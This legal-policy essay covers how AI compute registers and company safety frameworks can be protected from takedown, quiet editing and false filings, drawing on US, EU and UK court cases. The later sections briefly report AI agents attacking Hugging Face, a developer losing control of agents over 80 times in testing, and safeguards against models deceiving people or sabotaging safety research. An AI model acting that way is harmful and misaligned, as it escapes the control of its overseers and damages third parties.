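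A log is least useful for detecting filings that a company never made. A gap in the serial numbers shows only that someone removed an entry after the registrar accepted it. A missing filing leaves no gap because it was never assigned a number.

Compulsory "nothing to report" filings narrow this gap. Every developer on the list would have to file each quarter, even if only to state, "We neither began nor finished a training run above 10^26 operations between 1 July and 30 September." British companies must already confirm their details every year, even if nothing has changed. If the list has twelve developers and only eleven statements arrive, anyone can see which company is missing. If a secret run later comes to light, the company can't say that it forgot a form, because it will have signed a false statement.

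The registrar should have the same duty. If it must sign a new root every day, even when there are no new entries, readers will know within a day if it stops. They couldn't know that soon with CAISI's reports. A registrar could still sign an unchanged register for months, but readers would then notice that the quarterly filings were missing, and companies with unanswered receipts could prove that they had filed.

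These filings don't catch a developer that nobody has put on the list. The registrar could use chip sales records to find every company that owns at least, say, 20,000 advanced chips, and ask each one to file. Making every owner of a few chips file would produce thousands of empty forms, and the registrar would probably stop reading them.

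## What can courts do when a government takes a register down?

A reader with a saved root can prove that an entry has disappeared, but restoring it usually takes an official or a judge. In the closest precedent, the White House budget office took an entire US register of federal spending decisions offline in March 2025. Two watchdog groups sued, and the register was back within five months, mainly because a law passed by Congress named the records and set a deadline for posting them. Doctors who sued that year over deleted health pages had no such law to rely on. They got pages back even faster, but had to show which ones they used.

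### The spending database

When Congress gives a federal agency money, the agency can't spend it until the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases it. These decisions, called apportionments, are legally binding and may include conditions in footnotes. For a long time outsiders rarely saw them. In 2019 OMB held back about $214 million in military aid to Ukraine, and Congress learned of it through a whistleblower.

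In 2022 Congress ordered OMB to post each apportionment document online, footnotes included, within two business days of approving it. A second law that December made the duty permanent. OMB complied for almost three years and then took the database down without notice. OMB's director, Russell Vought, told Congress that the law forced OMB to disclose sensitive and "predecisional" information and made its communications with agencies less candid (Government Executive, 2025).

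| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2025 (approximate) | OMB takes the database offline |
| 8 and 14 April | Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and Protect Democracy sue |
| 21 July | Judge Emmet Sullivan orders OMB to restore the database |
| 9 August | The appeals court refuses to suspend his order |
| 15 August | OMB restores the database |
| 19 September | Both groups complain that documents are missing |
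| 28 January 2026 | Sullivan orders OMB to post the missing documents |
| 22 May 2026 | CREW asks him to set deadlines for compliance |

### Who can sue over a missing record?

A US federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered some concrete harm. Wanting the government to obey the law isn't enough. Lack of information can count as a harm, known as an informational injury, if the plaintiff passes a two-part test. Sullivan set it out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025):

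1. On the plaintiff's reading, a statute requires the government or someone else to disclose the information to it.
2. Going without the information causes the plaintiff the type of harm that Congress wanted to prevent.

OMB argued that the groups failed the first part because the law gave the right to the documents to the public at large, not to the groups themselves. Sullivan answered that the groups were part of the public. It also did not matter that CREW had never asked OMB for the documents, because the law required OMB to post them without a request.

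On the second part, OMB accepted that Congress wanted to give the public insight into spending, but argued that the two groups were only "middlemen" with their own interests. Sullivan thought people who pass information on to the public are doing what Congress wanted.

OMB also suggested other sources, such as freedom-of-information requests and quarterly budget reports. Sullivan found that none of them would supply each decision within two days in a usable format. A request can take months or years, and OMB would probably have claimed that the documents were exempt.

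Protect Democracy had also spent ten months building OpenOMB, a website that copied the government's data every day and made it easier to search. The site had 41,000 page views between its launch in October 2024 and the takedown. The takedown left it as an archive of old decisions, and Sullivan held that the lost value of this investment was an economic injury in its own right.

That finding mattered even more on appeal. Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, explained the refusal to suspend Sullivan's order in a statement attached to the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2025). She worried that if informational injury were defined too broadly, almost anyone could sue over almost any undisclosed file. A plaintiff must therefore show some "downstream consequences" of not having the information. She thought the two groups probably could, but she relied on Protect Democracy's financial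 loss and left open whether their other interests would be enough.

The government replied that Protect Democracy had brought the loss on itself by building the site. Henderson disagreed, because the group had spent its money relying on data that the government was already publishing, not out of fear of what the government might do next.

If a government took down a compute register, the safest plaintiff would be an organisation whose work depends on it. For example, a university that downloads the register every night and runs an alert service would have a stronger case than a citizen who occasionally looks up an entry. The university should keep records of what the service costs and who uses it.

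### Which laws did OMB break?

Neither spending law gave anyone a right to sue, so the groups relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people harmed by an agency's action ask a court to set it aside if it is "not in accordance with law". This claim was simple because OMB admitted that it wasn't complying. The government objected that the spending laws created no individual rights, but Henderson answered that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require any. The plaintiff's interests only need to be arguably among those the disclosure law protects.

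The choice of registrar affects whether plaintiffs can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers agencies but not the president personally or Congress. If a law made the president responsible for the register, or gave it to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, plaintiffs would probably need a separate right to sue.

CREW also brought two claims under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs how agencies collect and publish information. CREW won the first because the Act requires agencies to give the public "timely and equitable access" to their public information.

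CREW lost its second claim, that OMB should have given notice before closing the database. OMB argued that the lack of notice had done CREW no concrete harm, and CREW didn't respond to that argument, so Sullivan treated the point as conceded. He didn't hold that agencies can close a database without warning. Someone who archives a compute register could easily answer OMB's argument, since even a week's notice would give them time to save a last copy.

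### Would the constitutional argument work for AI records?

OMB mainly argued that Congress had no power to make it publish apportionments. It said that carrying out spending laws is the president's job, and that officials write less frankly if everything they write goes online within two days. It also claimed the deliberative process privilege, which protects internal advice that officials give before a decision.

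Sullivan rejected all of these arguments. He reasoned that apportionments are the decisions themselves, and that they bind agencies even if OMB changes them a week later. He called the extra work "a management issue; not a constitutional one". OMB's former general counsel had testified that complying with the law was straightforward.

Henderson relied more on history, citing the fights between Parliament and the Stuart kings over money and a clause in the US Constitution that requires a regular public account of government spending. She wrote that "congressional power is at its zenith" on appropriations.

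Most AI records don't have this support, because the Constitution has no clause about publishing records of the nation's AI chips. That probably matters little for companies' own filings, because Congress has broad power to regulate business and a company's chip-hours don't reveal discussions among a president's advisers.

A requirement to publish government decisions about AI models is more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Suppose Congress required the Commerce Department to post every order blocking a model within two days. The president could object that some orders rest on military or intelligence secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the president's control over such secrets comes from the Constitution itself. A year later, in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice*, three justices would have held an openness law unconstitutional as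 applied to outside advice on judicial nominees, because the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate judges. The majority avoided the constitutional question by reading the law narrowly.

Part of the apportionment rulings should still apply. An order that blocks a model is as final as an apportionment, so it isn't a draft or internal advice. Henderson also noted that the government had found no binding precedent that prevents Congress from limiting the deliberative process privilege. Congress could lower the risk further by requiring publication of only the date, legal basis and outcome of each order within two days, and keeping the sensitive evidence in a sealed annex.

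The spending argument does apply to computing time that the government pays for. If Congress required a public list of who receives time on federally funded supercomputers, it could defend the requirement on almost the same grounds.

Henderson was judging only whether the government was likely to win its appeal, and only one of the other two judges joined her statement. The appeals court therefore has yet to make a final ruling on the constitutional question.

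### What came back

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2025) declared the removal of the database unlawful and set it aside. It required OMB to put the website back online and publish everything it should have posted while the database was down. It also permanently banned OMB from removing the database or "otherwise ceasing to post" without permission from Congress. The ban therefore covers a database that stays online but is no longer updated, which an order only to restore the old pages would not have covered.

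Insisting that OMB fill the gap in the database was worthwhile. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Abused Spending Safeguards to Advance Its Agenda* found that in July 2025 OMB released administrative money for a fund that supports community lenders, the day after 26 senators complained about delays. In 2024 OMB had released the equivalent money about two weeks after Congress approved it. The database was offline in July, so this decision might have stayed hidden if OMB had resumed posting in August without adding the missing records.

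But the restored database was incomplete. Some footnotes allowed an agency to spend money only in line with a "spend plan" agreed with OMB, and OMB didn't publish the plans. A reader could see how much money an agency had received, but not the conditions on using it.

CREW found that at least 131 of the 2,245 documents OMB approved between 24 March and 5 September 2025, or 5.8%, had footnotes that mentioned unpublished terms. Before the takedown, the share was below 0.25%. The increase came during months when outsiders mostly couldn't see these footnotes.

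In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), Sullivan held that when a binding footnote makes spending depend on a plan, the plan becomes part of the apportionment, so OMB had to post it. OMB had argued that spend plans only informed its decisions, and that the previous administration hadn't published them either. The plaintiffs hadn't waited too long to complain, because they couldn't have known about the change until the database came back.

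Even this part of the case was slow. During that autumn's shutdown, the government missed an October deadline to reply and argued that its lawyers weren't allowed to work on the case. Sullivan ordered it to reply anyway. His January order set no date for posting the plans, and almost four months later CREW asked him for one, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Office of Management*. He issued further orders in June and July, but it is unclear whether OMB has posted every plan. Protect Democracy's *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) counted 182 apportionments with separate spend plans in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, so OMB was still using them heavily.

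The government's appeal moved slowly too. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Protect Democracy Project v. U.S. Office of Management and Budget*, the court postponed the written arguments several times at the government's request, and the plaintiffs did not object. Two senior Democrats on the congressional spending committees, Murray and DeLauro (2026), filed a brief arguing that OMB's noncompliance makes it harder for Congress to oversee spending and write laws. Public Citizen's *CREW v. OMB*, an account by CREW's lawyers that covers events up to the January 2026 order, describes the appeal as pending, and there is no sign of a decision since. If the government wins, it could take the database down again.

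*White House Blocks $2 Billion for Education* (Lieberman, 2026) uses OpenOMB data to track 35 education programmes with late or incomplete funding. By 1 September, for example, OMB had released $323 million of the $790 million Congress had approved for education research. The court had ruled only on publication, so OMB could publish these figures and still hold back the money.

### When no law names the record

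On 29 January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, gave federal agencies about two days to remove web pages that promoted "gender ideology". Health agencies deleted or altered pages on subjects including HIV prevention, contraception and health risks among teenagers. No statute required those particular pages to exist.

Doctors for America sued, and within about a week Judge John Bates ordered the agencies to restore the pages its members relied on. The doctors could show a concrete harm because they used the pages to treat patients. One worked at a Chicago clinic dealing with a chlamydia outbreak at a local school. In July 2025 Bates ruled in their favour on the main claims, finding that officials had acted without properly considering who depended on the information.

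This kind of victory is less secure than the one over the spending database. Bates faulted how the agencies made their decision, so an agency that spent a month weighing users' interests and wrote down its reasons might be able to delete the same pages lawfully. The relief also centred on pages the plaintiffs could show they used. Some of the restored pages carried a banner saying that a court had required their return and that the administration rejected their content on gender. A registrar could attach a similar banner to a restored compute entry unless the law prohibited it.

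The Department of Agriculture removed pages about climate change at around the same time, including tools that farmers used to plan for drought and heat. An organic farming association and two environmental groups sued in February. In May, shortly before a hearing, the department promised to restore the pages. The court never ruled on the dispute, so the case set no precedent.

In an earlier dispute, the Department of Agriculture took down thousands of inspection reports on laboratories, zoos and dog breeders in February 2017. The Animal Legal Defense Fund sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to post some records without waiting for a request. In 2019 a federal appeals court in California held that judges can order an agency to put such records back online, though the appeals court in Washington had held two years earlier that judges can only order the agency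 to give the records to the person who sued. Congress settled the matter for these reports by ordering the department to restore them, and they returned in early 2020, three years after they were removed.

The missing announcement about AI testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, looks more like these cases than like the spending database. Anyone who sued would have to show that they used the page and that the department removed it without good reason. A lawsuit over the capability reports that CAISI reportedly stopped publishing would be even harder to win. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can order an agency to act only if the law requires that specific action. No statute requires the reports, so a judge probably couldn't order CAISI to publish them.

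### The Federal Records Act and the criminal law

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to document their decisions and to keep the records until the National Archives allows their destruction. A registrar could not lawfully erase an entry from its servers without that approval. But the Act does not require agencies to publish their records, so an agency that takes a page offline and keeps a copy has probably complied.

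The Act also leaves most of the enforcement to the government, through three officials who all serve under the president. An agency head who learns that someone is unlawfully removing or destroying records must notify the Archivist of the United States and ask the attorney general to go to court. If the agency head does nothing, the Archivist must make the request instead and tell Congress.

Private plaintiffs can do little. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that they can't use the Federal Records Act to recover records. Under *Armstrong v. Bush*, a 1991 appeals ruling, they can still challenge an agency's record-keeping rules as inadequate, or ask a judge to order the agency head or the archivist to alert the attorney general, as the Act requires.

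The group American Oversight tried the second option in 2025, after senior officials discussed military strikes in a chat on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. In June a judge ordered the acting archivist, who was also the secretary of state and had been in the chat, to seek the attorney general's help with messages that might still be saved. The judge refused to order this for messages already deleted, because he saw no evidence that anyone could recover them.

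Criminal law appears tougher, at least as written. Anyone who wilfully and unlawfully conceals, removes or destroys a record filed in a US public office can face up to three years in prison, and an official who had custody of the record also loses their job. A compute entry filed with a registrar would fit that description well. Falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to twenty years in prison.

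But only prosecutors can bring these charges, and federal prosecutors answer to the attorney general. They would have to prove that the official knew the removal was unlawful, which is hard if a superior ordered it and a government lawyer approved it. Even a conviction wouldn't restore the entry. These laws are probably most useful to a junior official who needs a reason to refuse an order.

### Requests for documents in the EU

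In the EU, outsiders who want a missing record usually start by requesting it under Regulation 1049/2001, which lets any EU citizen or resident ask for documents that the Commission, Parliament or Council holds. The institution normally has 15 working days to reply, and another 15 if the applicant asks it to reconsider. After that the applicant can complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the EU's General Court.

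In the best-known recent case, Matina Stevi, a *New York Times* journalist, asked the European Commission in 2022 for text messages that its President, Ursula von der Leyen, had exchanged with the head of Pfizer while the EU was buying Covid vaccines. The Commission replied that it held no such documents. Courts normally presume that such statements are true.

On 14 May 2025 the General Court held that the journalist had overcome the presumption, because von der Leyen and Pfizer's chief executive had both talked about their exchanges in interviews. The Commission then had to explain credibly why it couldn't find the messages. It hadn't made clear where it had searched, whether anyone had deleted the messages, or whether von der Leyen had changed her phone, so the court annulled the refusal.

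The Commission had to answer the request again, but it didn't have to produce the messages. It still released none when it replied that summer, reportedly explaining that von der Leyen's chief of staff had looked at them in 2021 and decided they weren't worth keeping, and that von der Leyen had since replaced her phone. The judgment made the Commission explain what had happened to the messages, but this came four years after the decision not to keep them, when it was too late to save them.

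The same approach could help with the EU's missing list of models that pose systemic risk. If the Commission claimed that it held no notifications from developers, an applicant could cite a company's public statement that it had notified. The Commission might then admit that it held them but refuse to release them on grounds of commercial confidentiality. A request also can't make officials write a list that doesn't exist, but in *Typke v. Commission* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that data officials can extract from a database with a routine search counts as an existing document. A database of filings with a field for the developer's name would therefore be much more useful to applicants than a folder of emails.

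### Altering records and publishing late in Britain

In Britain, section 77 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 makes it an offence to alter, hide or destroy requested information to keep it from someone entitled to it. The penalty is a fine. A government department can't be prosecuted, but individual civil servants can.

The first conviction came only in 2020, when a court fined the town clerk of Whitchurch in Shropshire £400 for deleting a recording of a council meeting after someone asked for a copy. Investigators have often run out of time, because minor charges must usually be brought within six months and an applicant may not learn about a deletion until much later.

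The offence applies only after someone has made a request, which is a bigger gap for a public register. If a minister has a compute figure lowered on Monday and a journalist asks for it on Tuesday, the offence doesn't cover Monday's change. A law on registers should make it an offence to alter a published entry secretly at any time.

British courts can also review a failure to publish. During the pandemic, the health department had 30 days to publish a notice of each large contract it awarded, and it often took longer. The campaign group Good Law Project sued, and in February 2021 the High Court declared that the health secretary had acted unlawfully. The court found that the three opposition MPs who had joined the case didn't have standing, partly because it thought the group alone was a suitable plaintiff. As in the apportionment case, a precise deadline left the government little room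 to argue that it had complied. But the ruling came after the notices were already late, and a declaration doesn't carry a penalty.

### Wording that would make a remedy likely

The clauses below are suggestions for a US law. Other countries would need different wording on who can sue, but could keep most of the rest.

| Purpose | Possible wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Name the record | "The registrar shall publish every entry, every earlier version, and every document whose terms an entry incorporates." | OMB's unpublished spend plans |
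| Set a deadline | "The registrar shall publish each entry within two business days of receiving it." | Arguments about what counts as prompt |
| Keep it available | "The registrar shall keep all entries continuously available and up to date, and shall not close the register unless Congress so provides by law." | Takedowns, and registers that quietly go stale |
| Fill any gap | "After an interruption, the registrar shall publish everything that fell due during it, with the original dates." | Decisions that officials made while nobody could look |
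| Allow lawsuits | "Any person who uses the register, or has tried to, may sue the registrar to enforce this section." | The lack of a right to sue in the spending laws |
| Provide interim relief | "The court shall rule on a request for interim restoration within ten days. If a required entry is missing, it shall order the entry's return within three days, unless the registrar proves that this would cause specific and serious harm." | Months offline while lawyers argue |

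Even with a right to sue, not everyone could bring a case. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't turn every breach of a statute into an injury, so a plaintiff would need to show that the missing entry had some real effect on them. Congress can help by stating in the law that the register exists so that researchers, journalists and customers can monitor AI developers. A plaintiff who does that work could then show the harm that Congress wanted to prevent. The law should also let developers sue, because a company whose filing disappears may lose customers and can use a receipt to prove that it filed.

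Interim relief would have made the biggest difference in the apportionment case. CREW asked for a preliminary injunction on 18 April 2025. Under the suggested time limits, the database would have been back by about 1 May instead of 15 August.

The exception for serious harm is necessary because nobody can take back a secret once it is public. For that reason, US judges often suspend orders to release previously unpublished documents while the government appeals. Restoring an entry that had been online for a year before the registrar removed it is less risky, since anyone who wanted a copy has probably made one. The law could require almost automatic restoration for entries that were already public, and leave decisions about sealed annexes to the judge.

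Every court order should also set a deadline. Sullivan's January 2026 order was clear about what OMB had to post but not about when, and CREW had to go back to court to ask. The statute could avoid this by setting a default deadline of, say, five working days and requiring the registrar to publish a daily list of all documents that still haven't been restored.

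## What can be done when a company alters or withholds what it must publish?

California and New York leave safety frameworks and model reports on the developers' own websites, so a company can edit them quickly without a registrar's approval. It often has a good reason to do so, since frameworks are meant to change under these laws. Some developers have announced their changes and kept the old text online, but in other cases outsiders noticed the changes first.

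### Announced rewrites and quiet edits

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. It said it had made the policy clearer but didn't mention removing the ban. The Intercept, a news site, reported the change two days later. OpenAI replied that it still banned using its products to harm people or develop weapons, and that it wanted rules that were easier to apply.

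In early 2025 Anthropic took down a passage about the safety commitments that it and other companies had made to the Biden White House. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that runs a site tracking changes to AI companies' policies, noticed the removal. Anthropic said it still stood by the commitments and would add a section about them.

A company can also announce a rewrite but leave a change out of the announcement. In April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, with a list of the main changes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models without listing that change. Anyone who relied on the list would have missed it, so trackers have to compare the full texts even when a company says it has made changes.

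Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 was far more drastic than any of these edits, because it dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. But Anthropic published it as a new version, explained it and kept the earlier versions available, so critics could argue about the decision without first proving that something had changed. Laws on these documents should aim for this kind of openness, since a rule against weakening a framework might lead companies to promise very little from the start.

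### Changing a promise without editing it

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the first public accusation under it was that OpenAI had failed to do so, not that it had edited its framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

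OpenAI answered that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy, but said its substitute tests and internal experts had found none. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world in tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

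If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI effectively removed a safeguard from its framework by reinterpreting it in another document, so a tracker that compares versions of the framework would find no difference. The California attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and as of December 2026 there is no sign that it has sought a penalty under SB 53 from any company. To help with future disputes, any clarification that reduces what a company has to do should count as a change to the framework and carry the same duty to announce it.

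### What companies must announce

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly the same rule. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws because all three are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

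A 30-day deadline for publishing changes gives a company time to release a model under rules the public hasn't seen. Suppose Example Labs weakens its framework on 1 March, releases a model under the new rules on 5 March, and publishes the new text on 31 March. It has met the deadline, but for a month the public was reading rules the company no longer followed. A prosecutor could argue that leaving the old text up was misleading, but requiring publication before the new rules take effect would be easier.

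The FRONTIER Act proposed in Congress is slightly looser on deadlines. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives developers 30 days to publish a justification but sets no separate deadline for the new framework. Its definition of "material" is better, because it covers a significant change in how a company assesses or reduces catastrophic risk, and the bill lets a federal regulator write more detailed criteria. New York's Act does not define "material", so the company has to make the first judgement about whether it must tell anyone.

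These rules also cover only frameworks. If Example Labs edits a model's report six months after release to delete a restriction on using the model in power grids, neither New York's Act nor the federal bill clearly requires the company to mark the edit. The company must issue a new report only when it substantially modifies the model or, under the bill, the way it deploys the model.

None of the three texts requires a developer to keep versions it has replaced online. In New York, a company must keep for five years any text it redacts, but may delete text it published and later replaced. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to keep the full version of each yearly audit report for as long as a model is in use, plus five years, but it has no similar rule for old frameworks.

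### False statements and honest mistakes

California and New York ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also can't mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban could cover a blog post or an interview, because it isn't limited to the required documents.

It might not cover a compute figure, though. If Example Labs changed 8 × 10^26 operations to 2 × 10^26 on its website, it could argue that the number described a project's size, not a risk. The FRONTIER Act's ban covers every subject a model report has to address, including the release date, but compute isn't one of them. The ban also applies only to those reports, and only if the developer knows a statement is inaccurate.

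All three texts excuse a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely believed a figure but never checked it may fail the second condition. The exception is sensible for estimates. But suppose a company learns in June that a figure it honestly published in March was wrong. New York's Act doesn't expressly require a correction, and the company can say that the statement was reasonable when it made it. A compute register should require companies to correct an error within, say, ten working days of discovering it.

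### Small fines and few people who can seek them

The table compares the maximum penalties with the revenue of an imaginary developer that earns $50 billion a year.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $50 billion | Who can seek it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 0.002%, then 0.006% | State attorney general |
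| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | 0.73% if one violation lasts a year | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% | European Commission |

The imaginary developer would earn the $1 million fine in about ten and a half minutes. For a company just above the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold, the fine would be only 0.2% of a year's revenue. A daily penalty works better for an altered document because it keeps growing until the company restores the text.

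Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently break their duties, including the duty to publish a summary of training data. The Commission can also fine providers that give it incorrect or misleading information. These powers began in August 2026, and there is no sign that it had used them to fine anyone by December. The fines can be large, but the Act doesn't require providers to publish their training compute, so the Commission would mostly be punishing false statements that only officials could read.

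New York's Act doesn't give members of the public a right to sue, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The Midas Project could therefore complain about GPT-5.3-Codex but couldn't ask a judge to impose a fine. If an attorney general is busy or on good terms with the company, these laws may have no effect.

Tougher rules may be politically possible. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert warned that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. A duty to keep old versions online would be hard to use against competitors, because complying costs almost nothing.

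### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already used a broader law, suing OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests models and failed to follow its own internal policies. One claim relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other on public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

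The same argument would work against a company that published a compute figure it knew was false, although this case isn't about an edited document. The state wouldn't have to show that the figure concerned catastrophic risk.

Bonta is seeking court orders, the return of money gained through the alleged practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The penalties depend heavily on what counts as a violation. OpenAI reportedly told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If 80 incidents each counted once against both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson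 & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a sum based largely on that method of counting.

The lawsuit also shows how hard it can be to get records that a company hasn't published. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. His office says the company hasn't answered "detailed questions" about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. No court has ruled on these claims.

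*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, who thinks discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow adds that the public would get that benefit only if the case isn't settled before trial. A state that settles should therefore require the company to publish the disputed records. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records, which makes deleting them much riskier.

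Other states have similar consumer laws. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

Private groups can also use California's Unfair Competition Law. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it in November, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They ask for court orders because private plaintiffs can't collect the law's civil penalties. Private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this condition by spending resources, beyond the costs of the lawsuit, to respond to the practice it challenges. A watchdog that paid staff to reconstruct a deleted safety policy might therefore be able to sue.

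### Federal regulators, investors and false filings

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. In February 2024 it warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms of service could be unfair or deceptive. The warning mainly concerned companies giving themselves new rights over customers' data, so a changed compute figure would be a less familiar case. The FTC would probably have to show that the figure mattered to customers. It has opened an industry-wide investigation since the Hugging Face attack, but Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

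Securities law protects investors, who may care a lot about how an AI company uses its chips. But in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break the main rule against securities fraud. A company breaks it only if it says something false or makes its other statements misleading by leaving out a fact. The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public, because investors can also sue if its registration statement leaves out required information.

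Anthropic filed a second amendment to its registration statement on 10 November. Platkin LLP quotes Anthropic's warning that an AI catastrophe could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. If a company gave investors that warning but removed a similar one from its safety page, the investors' lawyers would ask why. They could also prove what the company had told investors, because the US securities regulator keeps the original filing and every amendment online. AI safety frameworks could have the same kind of archive.

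Criminal law is more useful for official registers than for company websites. Knowingly filing a false document with a New York public office, with intent to defraud the state, can bring up to four years in prison, and a false statement to a federal agency can bring up to five. Posting the same falsehood on a company's own site usually doesn't break these laws. The federal ban on falsifying records to obstruct an investigation applies to companies as well as officials, but prosecutors have to prove intent to obstruct. An edit made the day after a subpoena arrives is much stronger evidence of that intent than one made a month before.

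### Employees who know the real figure

A tracker can show that a published figure changed, but often only an employee knows that it was false from the start. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster might know that 15% of the chips went to automated research when the company reported 10%, but her job doesn't involve managing risk. She would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees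 who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. That law wouldn't help her much if the false figure was in a voluntary disclosure that broke no law.

New York's Act has no whistleblower section, although the state's general labour law protects current and former employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct. EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A compute register law should protect anyone who prepares, checks or supplies the data for an entry, including contractors and the staff of cloud providers.

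### The free-speech objection

A company in the United States can argue that a law requiring it to publish information violates the First Amendment. The main precedent supporting such laws is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. The Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service, if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Some appeals courts have since accepted other purposes, such as telling shoppers which country their meat comes from.

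Courts are much tougher on disclosure laws that they think force a company to take a position. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres tell clients about abortions available through the state. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define hate speech and misinformation. The state later agreed not to enforce those reporting requirements.

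California's AB 2013 is the closest test for AI. It requires developers to disclose information about their training data and took effect in January 2026, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) notes. xAI sued shortly before then, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. California defended the law as a requirement to give general, factual information about a commercial product. In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its claimed secrets too vaguely, and he didn't accept that the information would be useless to consumers.

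Rules that require companies to publish plain numbers seem safer from legal challenge than rules that require explanations. In November 2025 an appeals court temporarily blocked a California law that requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change, but not a related law that requires them to report their emissions. The court didn't explain the difference, so this is weak evidence. Still, a company would find it hard to call a count of chip-hours controversial. It could more easily challenge a duty to justify a weaker safety framework, because that requires its opinion about which risks matter.

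An official register also has a legal advantage over disclosure on company websites. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money went to charity. But the Court suggested that the state could publish the financial forms that fundraisers had to file. A compute register would work in much the same way, with the state publishing what companies file.

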